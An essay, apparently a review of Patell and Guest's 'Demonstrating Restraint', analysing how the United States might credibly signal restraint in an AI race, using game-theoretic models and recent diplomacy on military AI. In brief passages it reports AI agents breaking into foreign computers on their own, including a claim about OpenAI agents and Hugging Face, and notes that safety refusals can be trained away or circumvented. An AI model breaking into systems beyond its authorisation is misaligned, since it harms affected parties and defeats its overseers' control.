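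In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, imagine that the United States seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals might attack first if they feared that it would use the advantage to end their existence as independent states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed in it could be dangerous. Under the restraint they describe, the United States could still have powerful AI, but it would convince rivals beforehand that it would leave them alone even if it could easily trample them.

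### Four kinds of costly signal

The political scientist Kai Quek sorts costly signals into four kinds, based on when a state bears the burden and whether that burden depends on what it does later. Patell and Guest apply these categories to AI.

| Signal | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly vows never to use powerful AI against another country's sovereignty |
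| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for research on making AI systems obey written rules, including respect for sovereignty |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | The government commits itself to funding that research every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | The United States places AI chips in a foreign country that can seize them if it attacks a rival |

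Their mathematical model shows why the first and last kinds are more promising than the other two. In an illustrative example, peace is worth 0 and a preventive war is worth −5 to each side. Dominating its rival is worth 20 to an aggressive United States and 0 to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless it sees a convincing signal of restraint.

If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained government will accept a loss of up to 5, the amount it would lose in a war. An aggressive government will accept up to 25, because it avoids the war and also gains 20 later. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so accepting it doesn't prove restraint. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The reverse was true when Gorbachev gave up tanks, because a greedy state would have lost more by doing so than a frightened one.

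Tying hands and reducible costs can change what an aggressive government does later. If an aggressive United States would gain 20 by breaking its promise but lose more than 20 as a result, it will keep the promise. Both kinds of government would make the promise, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but it can rely on the promise either way. If an aggressive government would lose only 3 in reputation, it will break the promise and come out 17 ahead.

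The prospect of losing reputation probably would not deter a president from breaking a promise to an adversary. American voters might forgive the president if the country seemed stronger as a result, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could increase the penalty by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. The requirement would need careful wording to cover an attack run by AI. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an attack run by AI might do neither.

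Placing chips abroad would put property at stake as well as reputation. The United States could leave the chips there indefinitely because it could still use them over the internet. If it deposited money instead, it would eventually expect repayment, and an aggressive government could wait for the money before attacking. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a government with overwhelming power might take them back by force. To do so, it would have to strike its rival and seize the chips at the same moment, before the host could destroy them, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

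### Changes in power and aims

A promise made today may not bind a state that later becomes far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In the example, a penalty of 25 deters an aggressive government from trampling when the gain is 20. If AI raised the gain to 200, the penalty would hardly matter. Even a very valuable deposit of chips might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A good record helps less than it usually would, because the United States built that record while other countries could still resist it.

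Aims can change too, which they call the type shift problem. Voters may elect someone else, and the same leaders may want more once more is within reach, as German leaders did after 1893. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. If war would cost the rival c and being trampled would cost it D, the rival does better to wait only when

p × D ≤ c, or p ≤ c / D

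If c is 5 and D is 50, the rival will attack once it thinks p is above 10 per cent. It will do so even if it trusts the current president completely, so signals about present intentions cannot prevent the attack.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival with ordinary doubts. If it sees only a 15 per cent chance that the United States will ever gain a decisive advantage, it will tolerate a p of up to about 67 per cent (0.10 divided by 0.15), so fairly weak signals might be enough to prevent an attack. The signals also need to hold only until the rival catches up or finds some other protection. This is probably their best argument for trying to reassure rivals. But a rival with such doubts is unlikely to attack anyway, so it has less need of reassurance.

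### Making an attack impossible

A state could try to make an attack on a rival's survival impossible rather than just discourage it. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Developers could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order. Chips with built-in limits might enforce this, though the technology could take several years to develop.

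Weapons could also have built-in limits. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Its owner might fool it into detecting an attack that never happened, or the enemy might hide a real attack from it. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location.

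Patell and Guest also discuss automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts the power to American military data centres if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism. If a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would be far more serious with the power switch, since it could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

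For any of these guarantees to work, a rival would need proof that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who has a model's files can cheaply train it to stop refusing. An AI that won't design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that people turn into weapons, or help build a successor without that restriction.

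Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the most drastic of these measures today. They also propose more ordinary ones. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could stop the Pentagon from hiding details of secret AI weapons programmes from most oversight committees. Even a step like that might backfire, because a rival could take a new rule about AI weapons as a sign that the weapons were coming.

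### Whether restraint concedes too much

Many Americans would object that reassuring adversaries means making concessions to them, which the United States should not do. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States. A war with a country of nearly equal strength would be terrible even if the United States won. To make such a war less likely, it would give up only the ability to destroy its rivals. At times during the Cold War, the United States similarly arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

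That is a good reply to someone who simply dislikes doing China a favour, but it doesn't fully answer the deterrence model. If the United States bound itself because China might otherwise attack, Chinese leaders could conclude that the threat had worked and make another threat. Patell and Guest see part of this problem. They ask how the United States could prevent rivals from extracting less reasonable promises once it had shown that it could bind itself, but leave the answer to later research. Limits on both countries would help, because neither would have given way alone.

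### Human control of nuclear weapons

No government seems to have tried a reassurance as strong as putting chips in escrow. Governments have mostly made statements, which should reassure rivals only if a greedy state would have refused to make them.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had each made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China had not previously taken this position jointly with a rival.

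The two presidents' statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons reveals very little about what either government wants. A greedy state would probably have agreed to it, because a leader who plans to conquer a neighbour still wants to decide for himself whether to start a nuclear war. The presidents did not limit the use of AI to find submarines, interpret warnings or fight conventional wars, and they arranged no inspections. The statement may still have been useful as reassurance about accidents. Each country could reasonably have worried that the other would hand the launch decision to a machine that might make a mistake, and a shared position makes that a little less likely.

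### Summits on responsible military AI

In 2023 the Dutch government, with South Korea as co-host, began a series of international summits on the responsible military use of AI. Each ended with a declaration that was not legally binding.

| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | endorsed | declined |
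| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | declined | declined |

The refusals are poor evidence of greed, because a greedy state could have endorsed all three knowing that nobody would check what it did afterwards. They fit better with a wish to avoid even the appearance of accepting limits, or with the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. However, a government that really wants everyone to accept limits is in a Stag Hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and enough trust could solve the problem.

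### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Most countries want rules for such weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China abstaining. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against that year's resolution. Both the text and the American president had changed since the first vote, and the switch would have shown any rival relying on that vote how quickly a state's position can shift.

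The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the rules.

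Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference agreed to give a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

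A greedy state might refuse a treaty, and Russia had an obvious reason to, since it uses increasingly autonomous drones in a war of conquest. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russian diplomats dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits. But a frightened state might refuse as well, because inspectors would find it very hard to establish whether a rival's drones would need a pilot's approval in a war. A drone that needs approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could turn the first into the second with a software update.

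Although Ukraine has more reason than almost anyone to fear Russian drones, it was among the countries that supported binding rules or would have accepted them. This counts against the idea that a threatened state has to refuse such rules. It is not very strong evidence, because a person still chooses the target in most Ukrainian drones, so rules that preserved human control might not restrict Ukraine much for now. Under the consensus rule, any government that expected Russia to block a treaty could also support one without expecting to be bound by it.

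### The American and Chinese dialogue

China and the United States have also been talking about AI directly. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. At a second summit, in Washington in September, the two governments announced that they had established the dialogue and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

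AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and said that China did too, while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that before the channel can be used, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely case is an AI agent that on its own breaks into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

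Even a state bent on conquest would want this kind of channel, since it gains nothing from a war that starts by accident. It could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate AI attack as an accident. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes between the two, but the country affected may not be able to tell which has happened. The channel would reveal more about motives if each side had to report accidents in its most secret projects, because a government hiding a bid for dominance would lose the most by complying. Neither side has announced such a requirement, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

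Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Comparing them could give each country some idea of the other's best systems, if both were honest about those systems.

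The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would extend the 2024 position from nuclear weapons to war in general.

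It is unclear how much China agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control but did not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. An army could probably claim to comply if an officer ordered an operation and left every later decision to machines. Because nobody could tell whether either government had broken the agreement, it constrains neither of them.

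American actions that week probably mattered more to Beijing than the agreement on human control. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent saw no contradiction between the race and the agreement, which he regarded as separate matters. But the chip rules harmed China immediately, whereas even a United States that wanted power, not just security, could have promised human control without giving anything up.

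### Calls to slow frontier AI

Slowing down would be a more serious signal than any of these statements, because a state that slows down risks its lead. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

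Neither company promised to slow down alone, which is how a security seeker behaves when it doubts that others will hold back. Outside evaluators could make an agreed slowdown easier for Americans to check, but Chinese officials would have less reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. They may also remember that Amodei had earlier wanted democracies to gain lasting military superiority through AI.

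The companies also couldn't speak for the US government. In late September, CBS News reported Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also called for caution. He sounded more open after the summit. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also repeated that whoever wins the race wins. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

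Trump's refusal to slow down is some evidence of a power motive, because a greedy government that did not fear losing control of its AI would certainly have refused. But a government that wanted only security might have refused too.

### Refusing what nobody can check

A state may refuse a limit because it cannot tell whether its rival would comply. The earlier game shows how much this matters. Take a security seeker for which holding back while its rival races is worth −10, and leave aside the risk of losing control. Now let inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the state to rejoin the race, which is worth 2. If q is the chance that the rival complies, accepting the limit is worth

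4q + (1 − q)(2d − 10(1 − d))

Racing is still worth 2 + q, so the state should accept only if q is at least

(12 − 12d) / (13 − 12d)

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | How sure the state must be that its rival will comply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 11% |

Mediocre inspections do little to reassure rivals about AI. Even a state that wants only security, and is 80 per cent sure it can trust its rival, should refuse to agree to limits if inspectors would miss half of all cheating. With very good inspections, such a state can agree to limits with a rival it deeply distrusts, so a refusal becomes much better evidence of greed.

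Agreements on nuclear and biological weapons show how reassurance depends on verification. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and did give them up, but some Soviet officials believed that it had only hidden them.

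Most military uses of AI are as easy to hide as biological weapons. A limit on the largest training projects would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous drones, because those projects need big data centres. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were calculating, though, and developers may learn to do more with fewer chips.

A government's reasons for refusing an agreement can also help show whether it seeks security or power. A government worried about cheating would normally ask for inspections, as American negotiators did throughout the nuclear test talks. Trump has talked mainly about America's lead and about money. Bessent has given a defensive reason, saying that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that better American models are the best protection. A proposal for both countries to slow down, with thorough inspections of their data centres,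 would test these explanations. The United States would have reason to consider it if it feared only Chinese cheating, but would look for another objection if it wanted to stay ahead for its own sake.
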